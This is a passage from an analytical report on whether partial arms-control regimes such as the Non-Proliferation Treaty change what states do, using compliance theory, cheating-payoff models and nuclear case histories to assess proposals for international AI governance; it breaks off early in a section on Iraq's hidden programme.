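# Can a partial international regime change what states do? The arms-control record and the argument made for AI

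## The argument and what would make it true

An international regime is the set of rules, organisations and habits through which states govern a particular issue. The regime for nuclear weapons includes the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which most countries have promised not to acquire the bomb. It also includes the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the rules that exporting countries follow when they sell nuclear equipment. Similar regimes exist for chemical weapons, landmines, nuclear tests and long-range missiles. All have gaps. Some lack important countries, some don't cover important activities, and most have no dependable way to punish a government that cheats.

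In the last few years, people who work on AI governance have looked to the arms-control record for guidance. Many of them want states to limit, or at least monitor, the development of the most powerful AI systems. They argue that an agreement need not be universal, complete or strictly enforced to change what states do, provided that other states can see breaches and that violators lose standing. They are responding to the common objection that any such agreement would fail because some countries would stay out and others would cheat.

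### Who makes the argument

Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, treat success in arms control as a matter of degree. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which they count among the most effective agreements, has been violated. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, between Washington and Moscow, worked for years before collapsing. Still, they write, "even partially successful arms control agreements can be effective" at improving stability and reducing suffering. They also think legal form matters little. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement that limits missile exports, has had some success, while states at war have often broken binding treaties.

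For AI, the argument is based on computing power, or compute. Developers train the largest models on thousands of specialised chips that run for weeks. A government that wants to stop another country from developing such models can therefore restrict chip sales. The restriction can be "leaky" and still work, because a few smuggled chips are not enough to train such a model.

Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at the funder Longview Philanthropy, made the related point in the magazine Asterisk in 2023 that weak first rules can become stronger. He compares the early Non-Proliferation Treaty to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier". Over about three decades, shocks such as India's nuclear test in 1974 and the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991 prompted governments to add export controls, more inspectors and the threat of sanctions. Robichaud's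 optimism assumes that there will be enough warning signs to prompt action.

The most confident recent version comes from MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants states to halt work on artificial superintelligence (ASI, or AI far more capable than people) until someone can build it safely. In November 2025 its technical governance team published *Would ASI development in non-party states undermine a nonproliferation agreement?* "Partial adoption is not a deal-breaker," the team concludes. It thinks a coalition that included the United States, China and the countries that make advanced chips could deter, detect and if necessary disrupt dangerous projects elsewhere. But MIRI also thinks that waiting makes this harder, because better algorithms and hardware make a rogue project easier to run. If that is right, an AI regime would not have the three decades that the nuclear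 one took to mature.

Others focus on the two leading AI powers. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI, the most advanced systems, is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they add that states can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

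These writers expect different pressures to make states comply. MIRI's coalition could impose sanctions, conduct cyber operations and, in extreme cases, seize or destroy hardware. Lamberth and Scharre put most weight on reciprocity, the fear that a rival will respond to a violation in kind. Neither position holds that loss of standing is enough by itself, which is the version of the argument that requires the least enforcement and is the hardest to defend.

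### Partial, effective and decisive

A regime can be partial because it lacks relevant states, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did when France and China declined to join. It can leave out relevant activities, as the 1963 test ban treaty did with underground explosions. It can also lack the power to enforce its rules. The remedies differ, since inspectors can do little about a country that never signed, and adding signatories helps little if nobody responds to violations.

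Monitoring means gathering information about what states do, through inspectors, satellites, seismic sensors, intelligence services or private groups. Verification means judging from that information whether a state is keeping its commitments. Enforcement means deliberately punishing a breach, for example with sanctions, loss of trade or military force. Different bodies often do these jobs. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the IAEA inspects nuclear sites and can report a violator to the United Nations Security Council, but only the Council can impose sanctions or authorise force. Under the START treaties, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, the United States and Russia inspected each other and settled disputes in a joint commission where both had to agree.

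Reputational damage is the loss a state suffers when others learn of a breach and then trust it less or treat it worse. It differs from enforcement in that no council needs to vote on it. For example, a government that doubts a neighbour's word may drive a harder bargain the next time the two negotiate.

Compliance is also different from effectiveness. Compliance is conduct that matches the rule, whatever the reason. Effectiveness is the difference between what states do under the regime and what they would have done without it. A landlocked country that promises not to build submarines will comply, but its promise will have no effect. A state that builds 1,200 missiles under a treaty limit of 1,000 is violating the treaty, but if it would otherwise have built 3,000, the treaty has greatly changed its behaviour.

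A regime is decisive when it reverses a state's choice on the matter it governs. Making a weapon more expensive, delaying it or changing how a government talks about it are real effects, and delay can be valuable, but none of them is decisive. Without a distinction like this, the argument for partial regimes is nearly impossible to test, since almost any treaty changes something. To show that a regime was decisive, one has to name a state, say what it would otherwise have done, and show that it did something else because of the regime.

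### When does breaking a commitment pay?

A simple rule helps show what a partial regime needs. Suppose a state is thinking about breaking a commitment. Let B be what it would gain by breaking the commitment rather than keeping it, p the chance that others find out in time to respond, and C what the state would lose if they do. Its expected loss is p × C, so it breaks the commitment when B is greater than p × C.

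Suppose the benefit of cheating, B, is 10 and the punishment if caught, C, is 20, in any units. If the chance of being caught, p, is 0.3, the expected penalty is 6, and the state cheats. If better monitoring raises p to 0.6 and the punishment stays the same, the expected penalty is 12, and the state complies. Cheating stops being worthwhile once p passes 0.5, the ratio of B to C.

| Situation | B | p | C | p × C | Result |
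|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak monitoring | 10 | 0.3 | 20 | 6 | Breaks |
| Better monitoring | 10 | 0.6 | 20 | 12 | Keeps |
| Huge penalty, no monitoring | 10 | 0 | 200 | 0 | Breaks |
| Perfect monitoring, no penalty | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Breaks |
| Outsiders raise the gain | 14 | 0.6 | 20 | 12 | Breaks |
| Little time left to respond | 10 | 0.6 | 12 | 7.2 | Breaks |

Monitoring and penalties multiply, so neither can fully replace the other. If either p or C is zero, the regime deters nobody, no matter how large the penalty or how good the monitoring. Good monitoring can make up for weak penalties, but only if C is larger than B.

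This is also a reason to combine imperfect methods. If two independent methods each have a 30 percent chance of catching a violation, both miss it 49 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7), so together they catch it 51 percent of the time. In the example above, that is just enough to tip the state towards compliance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defends a mix of incomplete methods because "one should not let perfect be the enemy of good". But the calculation assumes that the methods are independent, and a government that has worked out how to hide a data centre from satellites has probably thought about informants and electricity records as well.

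Countries outside the regime weaken it mainly by raising B. In the case of AI, MIRI says that firms in non-member countries could undercut firms that bear the cost of safety rules, researchers could move abroad, and members could fear that a less cautious country would overtake them. All of these make it harder to keep a promise. Outsiders can also lower p, since a member could move forbidden research to a place where nobody is looking. MIRI proposes keeping advanced chips from non-members so that their freedom from the rules is of little use. It accepts that a pause without global coverage cannot fully remove the danger, because one successful project outside the agreement could undo everyone else's restraint. A partial nuclear regime, by contrast, can still be worth having after it fails in one country.

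The three quantities also affect one another. Monitoring may reveal military or commercial secrets, so a regime that raises p can also raise B by making membership less attractive. *Proving the Negative*, published by War on the Rocks in August 2026, considers a modest agreement under which the United States and China would declare large AI training runs in advance, without capping them. Each country would give up less than under a cap, so it would be less tempted to break the agreement. But according to the article, even this would not attract a country that expected its lead in AI to bring a lasting and decisive advantage.

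Sytsma and Moon reach a similar result with a more elaborate model in RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of work. In the model, two rival states first choose how closely to oversee their own AI industries. Then, in each period until AGI arrives, they choose whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret. Fear partly deters a state that expects to share in a catastrophe it might cause, which amounts to a lower B. But only detection can deter a state that cheats simply to get there first. As AGI appears to come closer, the time left to punish a cheater shrinks, so C falls even if monitoring stays just as good. Sytsma and Moon recommend early preparation of penalties that would still apply after AGI arrives.

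The rule is crude because it assumes that a government decides as one and knows its odds, when in practice ministries disagree and leaders misjudge. It also treats B as fixed, although regimes sometimes change it. Robichaud notes that American and Soviet protection made nuclear weapons less useful to allies who agreed to go without them.

### Who punishes a bad reputation?

If a regime has no enforcement power, C has to come from somewhere else, and the usual candidate is reputation. Guzman (2006), in *Reputation and International Law*, explains how this is supposed to work. A government with a record of keeping its word can make more credible promises, so other governments offer it more in return when they negotiate. After a violation, future partners trust its promises less and offer less for them. States with many negotiations ahead have the most to lose, and an isolated state has little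 to lose.

In Guzman's model, observers know roughly what a state would gain by breaking a rule, and they have a belief about how much it would give up to keep one. Suppose they expect a state with a good reputation to give up as much as 8, and a state with a bad reputation to give up as much as 3. If the first state breaks a rule for a gain of 5, observers are surprised and lower their opinion of it. If the second does the same, they learn nothing new. Keeping a rule doesn't improve a state's reputation either when observers already expected it to comply. If Iceland and Lesotho promised not to invade each other, neither would earn any credit for keeping the promise.

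If the gain from a violation were 15, observers would expect either state to violate, so neither would lose reputation by doing so. Guzman accepts this and argues that reputation can tip a close decision but will be outweighed by a strong enough motive. C therefore depends partly on B, and its reputational part disappears when the stakes are highest, which is a problem for arms control. If governments come to believe that the first country with superintelligence will dominate the rest, few of them will be shocked when one breaks a pledge to hold back.

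Guzman also discusses an objection from the political scientists George Downs and Michael Jones, who argue that a state has several reputations rather than one. A state may keep its trade agreements and neglect its environmental ones, and others will judge it separately in each field. Guzman finds this plausible but does not think it defeats the theory, because a state with a good name in trade still has reason to protect it there. That is a fair answer to the claim that reputation never matters, but it gives less support to relying on reputation to sustain an AI agreement. A state that breaks its AI commitments may lose only the chance of future AI agreements, which it may not want. Other governments can penalize it in another field, for example by restricting trade, but then they are enforcing the rule and will have to bear the burden of doing so.

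A government may also care about other kinds of reputation. Guzman mentions reputations for toughness and resolve, and a leader may think that defying a treaty improves both.

Evidence from war suggests that reciprocity restrains states more than reputation does. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a longer study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), concludes that fear of enemy reprisal, not international condemnation, restrains armies in the heat of battle. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. CNAS acknowledges that peacetime is different because states then have many other threats and inducements available. Most proposals for AI concern peacetime development, but anyone who credits a regime's success to reputation still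 needs to check whether the parties were simply afraid of each other.

### The selection effect

In the early 1990s a group of scholars, among them the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes, observed that states usually keep their treaties even though punishment is rare. They concluded that most violations come from vague rules, weak administration or changed circumstances, and are better managed through consultation and assistance than punished. They also thought that openness could deter by itself, because a state that expects discovery expects to gain less. In the rule above, the expected gain becomes (1 − p) × B instead of B, since others may act in time to deny the state its gain. With B = 10 and C = 20, the tipping point for p then falls from one half to one third.

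Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but rejected the lesson drawn from it. They imagine a school board member who cuts the rehearsal budget, then attends some concerts and counts the mistakes. The orchestras play as accurately as before, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, without noticing that the orchestras have switched to easier music. Governments can also choose which commitments to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating agreements they expect to break. High compliance may therefore mean only that most treaties require little.

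Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's difficulty by its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They model two countries that would each set a tariff of 100 percent if left alone. In general, an agreement holds only if punishment would hurt a violator at least as much as the violation would benefit it. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, so each side must threaten a longer punishment. A 5 percent cut needs only two periods of retaliation, but even a threat to retaliate forever can't sustain a cut deeper than about 37 percent. These figures come from a hypothetical tariff war, but the same pressure applies to weapons, so mild limits may survive on goodwill while demanding ones probably need enforcement.

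Their challenge is an example of the selection effect, in which a treaty appears to work because most of the states that join it already meant to comply. Suppose a treaty has ten members and p × C is 12. Seven do not want the forbidden weapon, so B is below zero for them. For the other three, B is 5, 10 and 30. Nine of the ten comply, but the treaty has changed the behaviour of only two. If the three tempted states had stayed out, compliance would have been perfect and the treaty would have had no effect. Compliance rates can therefore make a shallow treaty look better than one that attracts tempted states and sometimes fails to make them comply.

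Selection can also happen among weapons. Both studies by Lamberth and Scharre find that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable. Blinding lasers, for example, are easier to control than nuclear missiles.

The most useful evidence comes from cases in which B was clearly above zero, such as a country that had a weapons programme or a dangerous neighbour when it joined. Even then the order of events matters, because a government may abandon a weapon for its own reasons and sign the treaty afterwards. Cases in which monitoring or penalties changed while the motive stayed roughly the same also help. If conduct shifted soon after inspectors arrived or left, the regime probably had something to do with it. Records of private deliberations are better still, if they show officials weighing the risk of discovery or the loss of aid and trade. Statistical studies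 across many treaties try to compare members with similar non-members, but researchers have to guess at motives that historians can sometimes document.

A state that joined a treaty with no interest in a weapon may acquire one years later, when a rival arms itself or a new leader takes over. Selection may well explain why it signed. But if it then holds back because the consequences of leaving or cheating have become too serious, the treaty has had an effect that nobody could have seen when it signed. Compliance studies that cover only a few years will tend to miss this effect, which is probably the best reply defenders of shallow agreements have to Downs and colleagues.

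All such comparisons depend on an estimate of what would have happened without the treaty. Downs and colleagues suggest using the situation when the parties signed, or the trend before that, and admit that both are crude. Forecasts from the time are another option, but overly pessimistic ones will make any treaty look successful.

The most relevant cases for AI would be ones where great powers gave up something they badly wanted. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* reports no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacks a ready substitute. A substitute lowers B, since a state that can do the same job with another weapon gives up less. It is doubtful that advanced AI has a substitute, and a regime that cannot lower B would need stronger monitoring and penalties than most arms agreements have had.

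## The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the number of nuclear-armed states

Nuclear weapons are the best-known example of a powerful technology that most countries have gone without. More than 30 states have explored building them, according to the study *Durable institution under fire?*. Nine have them today: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. In the 1960s American officials feared that many more would. Supporters of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) give it much of the credit for keeping the number below what was feared, although important countries stayed out at first and the treaty has no means of enforcement of its own.

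### The bargain of 1968

Ireland began calling for a treaty in the 1950s. In 1961 the United Nations General Assembly adopted an Irish resolution under which countries with nuclear weapons would not hand them over and other countries would not acquire them. The former American diplomat Ford explains in *Evaluating the NPT* (2014) that these two promises became the first two articles of the NPT. Gibbons (2021) notes that the United States and the Soviet Union began drafting a text only in the mid-1960s, after weighing what widespread proliferation would mean for them. The treaty opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970.

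The Non-Proliferation Treaty divides countries into two classes. Those that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 may keep their arsenals but must not help other countries get nuclear weapons. All the others promise never to seek nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to check that they aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. In return, the treaty recognizes their right to peaceful nuclear energy, and the nuclear powers promise to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament.

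Both concessions are loosely worded. According to Ford, some governments wanted to make their own restraint conditional on disarmament, and others wanted a firm duty to share nuclear technology. The American and Soviet negotiators, who led the drafting, refused that condition, and the proposals for compulsory sharing also failed.

The early regime was partial in its membership, its restrictions and its means of judging breaches. Knox and Squassoni (2021) count 57 members at the end of 1970. Besides France and China, the countries outside it included Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa, some of which had active weapons programmes. The treaty also left members free to enrich uranium and reprocess spent reactor fuel, the two ways of making bomb material, for peaceful purposes. A country could therefore keep its promise and still come within "a screw's turn" of a weapon,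 as Robichaud puts it in Asterisk. There was no international procedure for deciding that a member had broken the treaty itself, and there still is none.

Safeguards had a similar gap. Under the standard agreement, a government declares its nuclear materials and facilities, and inspectors check them. Inspectors could confirm that no plutonium was missing from a declared plant but learn nothing about an undeclared one. A careful cheater would therefore work at undeclared sites, where the chance of detection was low. The IAEA changed its approach only after the 1991 Gulf War exposed Iraq's secret programme. It then drew up an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in states that choose to accept it.

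### What governments added after India's test

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device and called the explosion peaceful. India had not signed the NPT, so the test did not violate the treaty, but the plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for research. Countries that sold nuclear equipment had good reason to worry that their exports would be used to make the next bomb.

Exporting states agreed on terms of sale. The "trigger list" of 1974 set out the items that exporters should sell only if the buyer put them under IAEA safeguards. The main exporters also began to meet as the London Club, which became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and adopted voluntary guidelines for sensitive exports. Governments then wrote the guidelines into their own laws. These controls reached countries outside the treaty, because a government that had never signed it still needed to buy reactors and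 specialised parts from governments that had agreed on the list.

Experts disagree about how well the controls have worked. Robichaud thinks they held up surprisingly well, even against the smuggling network of A.Q. Khan, who is often called the father of Pakistan's bomb. Ford gives more weight to the damage Khan's network did by helping to make uranium enrichment cheaper and easier to obtain. Ford also argues that the treaty encouraged enrichment to spread, because many governments read its article on peaceful uses as a right to produce fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. The controls almost certainly made a bomb slower and more expensive to build, but they were not enough to stop a government that was willing to spend the money and wait.

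The treaty's membership also grew quickly, to 91 states by the first review conference in 1975. France, China, Argentina and Brazil joined in the 1990s. The treaty originally had a 25-year term, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. It now has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined.

Some regions went further and created nuclear-weapon-free zones, whose members promise not to make, acquire, test or possess nuclear weapons. The oldest regional treaty, the Treaty of Tlatelolco, covers Latin America and the Caribbean. It dates from 1967, before the NPT, but the last of the region's 33 countries, Cuba, did not sign until 1995. The South Pacific, Southeast Asia, Central Asia and parts of Africa followed. Robichaud argues that a zone helps neighbours reassure one another and so avoid an arms race that none of them wants.

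That may be a good reason to have zones, but the zones are weak evidence of whether a treaty can restrain a country that is tempted to build a bomb. Fuhrmann and Li's *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment* studied all 109 states eligible to join one and found that states with military conflicts or nuclear resources were less likely to ratify. This is the selection effect again, since the governments with the most reason and the most means to build a bomb were the most reluctant to renounce it.

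### Forecasts and outcomes

The best-known forecast of nuclear proliferation came from President Kennedy, who said in March 1963 that "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four countries had them at the time. Five more have acquired them since and still have them, according to Bressler's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. South Africa also built six warheads and later dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their soil when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

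Kennedy was relying on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, which named eight countries that might have the bomb by 1973. Robichaud quotes the list. Four of the eight built nuclear weapons, but only China and Israel had done so by 1973.

| Country on the 1963 list | Nuclear weapons | Membership of the NPT |
|---|---|---|
| China | Tested in 1964 | Joined in 1992, as a nuclear power |
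| Israel | Built a bomb in 1967 | Never joined |
| India | Tested in 1974 | Never joined |
| South Africa | Built six, then dismantled them | Joined in 1991, after dismantling them |
| Sweden | None | Joined in 1970 |
| Australia | None | Joined in 1973 |
| West Germany | None | Joined in 1975 |
| Japan | None | Joined in 1976 |

China, Israel, India and South Africa all built nuclear weapons outside the treaty, while the four states that joined early built none. Supporters of the treaty will see this as a success. Sceptics will answer that the first four stayed out because they wanted the bomb, and that the other four joined because they had decided, or were about to decide, against it. The list is equally consistent with both explanations.

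Another reason a wrong forecast is weak evidence is that forecasters mostly asked who could build a bomb. The British politician Denis Healey wrote in 1960 that no country with the physical ability to build one had yet resisted the temptation, but he had only a handful of cases to go on. The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) expected only one new nuclear power between 1966 and 1976, but after India's test it listed ten countries with the potential and the incentive to follow. That jump after a single explosion probably reflects alarm as much as knowledge. Such forecasting continued after the Cold War. Potter (2010), in *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint*, observes that predictions of a new cascade rest on assumptions poorly informed by research on why countries gave up the bomb in the past.

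The trend before the treaty is another possible baseline. Six countries built nuclear weapons in the 23 years from 1945 to 1968, or about one every four years. Four have done so in the 58 years since. At the earlier pace, about 15 more would have done so by now, for a total of 21, which is within Kennedy's range. But the earlier pace was unlikely to last even without the treaty. The first countries to build the bomb were mostly great powers with large scientific establishments and powerful rivals, and only a limited number of countries were in that position.

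### The statistical evidence

Researchers have tried to measure the treaty's effect by comparing members with non-members. Bressler's second essay, CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, reports a count of 13 quantitative studies, of which six found less proliferation among members and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The count leaves the question largely open because the studies draw on the same short history and the same few countries that sought nuclear weapons.

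Bressler considers *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), by Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, the most advanced study. It covers 1970 to 2000 and treats each country in each year as a separate observation, called a country-year. Fuhrmann and Lupu first estimate how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, given what is known about it. They then match country-years that are similar on this estimate and other variables, but where one country had joined and the other had not. For example, two countries in 1980 might have similar economies and rivals and seem equally likely to ratify, though only one did. If the country outside the treaty is more likely to be pursuing a weapon, the treaty may be the reason.

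A country outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had an estimated 6.65 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in any given year, compared with 1.14 percent for a member.

Bressler takes the result seriously but doubts, partly for practical reasons, that anyone can identify the treaty's effect for certain. Governments hide their nuclear programmes, so researchers have to guess when those programmes started and stopped. There are also so few cases that recoding one or two can change a study's conclusion.

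The deeper problem is the selection effect. Bressler imagines three governments. One never wanted the bomb and signs gladly, another wants it but signs under pressure from allies, and the third has new leaders who regret that their predecessors signed but fear the alarm that expelling the inspectors would cause. The treaty restrains only the last two, but all three look the same in the data. The last two also have good reason to hide that they were tempted, because admitting it would attract suspicion.

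An ideal test would compare the world with a copy of it in which the treaty never existed, or assign membership by lottery. Neither is possible. Bressler therefore suggests that this may be what the econometricians Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke call a "fundamentally unidentified question", one that no analysis of the available data can answer.

Matching accounts only for differences that researchers can measure. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that an unmeasured difference would have to be quite large to reverse their finding, and Bressler concludes that the evidence is strong if unmeasured differences are small. That condition is demanding here because a government's private wish for a nuclear weapon is hard to measure and affects both whether it joins the treaty and what it does afterwards. The true effect is probably smaller than the sixfold difference in Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimates,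 though it would be surprising if it were zero.

There are other reasons to expect the treaty to have some effect. Bressler notes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its safeguards. North Korea, the only member to withdraw, left three years before its first test. Inspections also give other governments information they can act on. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* argues that this is the treaty's main value, since neither the NPT nor the IAEA was designed to punish anyone. Membership may also change domestic politics, because companies that run nuclear power stations depend on foreign trade and don't want a weapons programme to disrupt it.

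### Alliances, superpower pressure and sanctions

Much of what kept countries from acquiring nuclear weapons came from outside the treaty. The United States promised to defend allies that went without them. It also arranged for some NATO members to deliver American nuclear weapons in wartime, which Ford describes as largely intended to keep those allies from developing their own. The Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions among its Warsaw Pact allies. These arrangements began before the treaty and would have given many countries a reason to go without nuclear weapons even if there had been no treaty.

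Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) presents a formal model in which the treaty rests on collusion between the two superpowers. Neither Washington nor Moscow wanted more nuclear powers, because new ones would reduce the superpowers' military advantage and influence over allies, and might drag them into other states' nuclear wars. China's first test, in 1964, had surprised both. Each could put pressure on its own side, and each had more reason to do so if the other did the same.

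This account explains why two enemies who agreed on little else cooperated on the NPT, but it explains less well what happened after 1991. Bressler finds the model convincing for the Cold War, but points out that France, China, Argentina and Brazil joined, and members made the treaty permanent, when there was no longer a Soviet Union to collude with. *Durable institution under fire?* offers a partial answer, that the United States was by then strong enough to promote the regime largely by itself.

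A third explanation gives most of the credit to American sanctions. From the late 1970s, US law made sanctions automatic for countries that pursued nuclear weapons. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that sanctions rarely stopped existing programmes but deterred governments from starting new ones. He thinks people underrate sanctions because of a selection effect, the opposite of the one that makes treaties look more effective than they are. Governments that fear sanctions give up early or never begin, so the United States imposes them only on the most determined, and those sanctions nearly always fail.

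Nearly a dozen countries began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since, according to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*. That timing fits the change in American policy, but the late 1970s also brought export controls and many new members of the NPT, so timing alone can't show which mattered most. Miller's better evidence is which countries stopped trying. Before the policy change, the countries seeking nuclear weapons included friends of the United States such as France, Israel, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. Afterwards they were countries outside its influence, such as Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, according to a passage by Miller quoted in The Dish's *Our War Against Nuclear War* (2014).

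Those last four were all members of the NPT while they pursued weapons. If membership had been the main restraint, it should have held them back too. They had no relationship with Washington that they were afraid to lose. Civilian nuclear power may add to the same pressure. Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, finds that countries with nuclear power programmes are no more likely than others to seek weapons, partly because the programmes attract monitoring and give a country more to lose from sanctions.

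In an ISSF roundtable on Miller's work, Coe objects that Miller neglects the role of the Soviet Union. A second weakness in the theory is that American enforcement was selective. Bell et al. (2023) count nonproliferation as a major success of American policy, but the achievements they list include deals in which the United States accepted the Israeli, South African and Pakistani arsenals as long as they stayed opaque. A penalty that depends on one powerful country also depends on that country's other interests.

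### Why South Korea, Taiwan and Sweden stopped

South Korea's case helps to separate these causes. It began a nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, when it faced a hostile North Korea and the United States was withdrawing some of its troops. It had signed the NPT in 1968 but did not ratify it until 1975, when the programme was under way and the United States was pressing it to stop. In 1976 it cancelled the purchase of a French plant that could have extracted plutonium from spent reactor fuel. The threat from the North remained, but South Korea now risked losing American support if it continued the programme.

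Taiwan's case is harder to explain by the treaty alone. Taiwan ratified the NPT in 1970 but continued its weapons research, which ended for good only in the late 1980s, when the United States insisted that Taiwan shut it down. According to Brown University, Miller's research found that South Korea and Taiwan had both started weapons programmes but held off because they were reluctant to damage their ties with the United States. This is compatible with his finding that sanctions rarely stop a running programme, because the two governments gave way to a threat before Washington had to carry it out in full.

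In these cases it makes little sense to credit the guarantee or the threat alone, because the threat was largely to withdraw the guarantee. American protection left South Korea and Taiwan with less to gain from a bomb, and they risked losing that protection if they pursued one. Neither incentive applies to a country without such a protector.

Sweden was neutral and had no formal alliance with the United States. It seriously considered nuclear weapons in the 1950s, moved away from them during the 1960s and signed the NPT in 1968. Ford attributes the end of the Swedish effort, like the South Korean and Taiwanese ones, to a combination of American pressure and formal or informal guarantees. The order of events suggests that Sweden formalized a decision it had already largely made when it signed the treaty.

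Ford argues that most of the countries that gave up nuclear weapons or programmes also did so for reasons other than the NPT, and that joining the treaty confirmed a choice they had already made. In South Africa, the white minority government wanted to dispose of its weapons before handing over power. Argentina and Brazil stopped after their military governments fell and their rivalry eased. Western donors gave the former Soviet republics economic aid on condition that they joined the NPT.

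Ford still thinks the treaty has done more good than harm, and his own cases suggest one way it helped. A government could join to show, in a recognised way, that it had stopped weapons work, and other governments had a standard demand to make of it. When Washington pressed South Korea to ratify, it was asking for a commitment that included inspections, which would make it harder to resume weapons work in secret. The treaty was not decisive in South Korea, but without it the pressure might have been harder to apply and easier to evade.

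These cases give little support to the idea that loss of standing is enough to change what a state does. South Korea and Taiwan were responding to one ally that could do them great harm, and disapproval from other countries seems to have mattered much less. Robichaud partly disagrees. He suggests that the global norm against acquiring nuclear weapons may have mattered more than guarantees, controls or sanctions, since the weapons have little military or political value for most members. He may be right about those countries, but they were also the least tempted to begin with.

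### The treaty in 2026

Members review the NPT every five years. The eleventh review conference opened in New York on 27 April 2026 and ended four weeks later, the third in a row to end without an agreed document. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant, and in 2015 the United States blocked agreement.

This time the dispute was about Iran. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports that the United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran on 28 February, and that Iran was refusing to let inspectors into sites the United States had bombed in June 2025. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, produced four drafts in search of language that everyone could accept. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*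 (2026), the last draft no longer mentioned North Korea's weapons or a successor to the expired American-Russian treaty on nuclear arsenals. It kept one bracketed paragraph, which included a line that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) cites diplomats who said the American delegation insisted on keeping the language about Iran. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear facilities.

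The review conference's failure changed no country's legal obligations, as the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, pointed out. Review conferences had failed before without causing countries to leave the treaty. But the American representative suggested that the review process might have lost its relevance. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026), by the head of the Arms Control Association in Washington, argues that governments still support the treaty in words but do too little to carry it out. The next conference is due in 2031.

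The great powers still say they share an interest in preventing proliferation. After meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, the leaders of the United States, China and Russia agreed to "conduct a dialogue" on the subject, though ECFR's *From declaration to feasibility* calls the language modest. If the regime rests on agreement among the strongest states, as Coe and Vaynman argue, that matters more than the lack of a conference document. Such agreement is harder to maintain among three powers than between two.

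The more immediate danger is that Iran will leave the treaty. It would be only the second country to do so, after North Korea. Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО* reported that in November the head of the Iranian parliament's national security committee said parliament could quickly pass a withdrawal law if the leadership decided on it. *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (Khatiri, 2026) reports that the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, had said on 1 November that Iran remained a member and was keeping its commitments. It also cites a member of the national security committee who opposed withdrawal because other countries could take it as a sign that Iran was moving towards a weapon, and act against it. This is close to Bressler's example of leaders who regret a predecessor's signature but fear what leaving would reveal. But Iran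 has already been bombed while a member, so the threat of attack may no longer be much of a reason to stay.

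## Iraq, North Korea and Iran: what happened when violations were found

Iraq, North Korea and Iran all joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, accepted IAEA safeguards and then hid nuclear work from the inspectors. All three had strong reasons to want a bomb, or at least the ability to make one quickly, although Iran has always denied seeking one. That seems to set them apart from most members, which sceptics say were asked to give up something they did not want. They are also an unfavourable sample for judging the treaty, because a list of known violators leaves out every government that the inspectors deterred.

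### Iraq's hidden programme

Iraq had a safeguards agreement from the 1970s and began a secret weapons programme in the 1980s. The IAEA missed it for about ten years. Baute, who ran the IAEA's Iraq office, explains in *Timeline Iraq* (2004) that governments assumed members would keep their promises, so inspectors did not look for undeclared work. Iraq did much of its secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a research centre that inspectors were already visiting.

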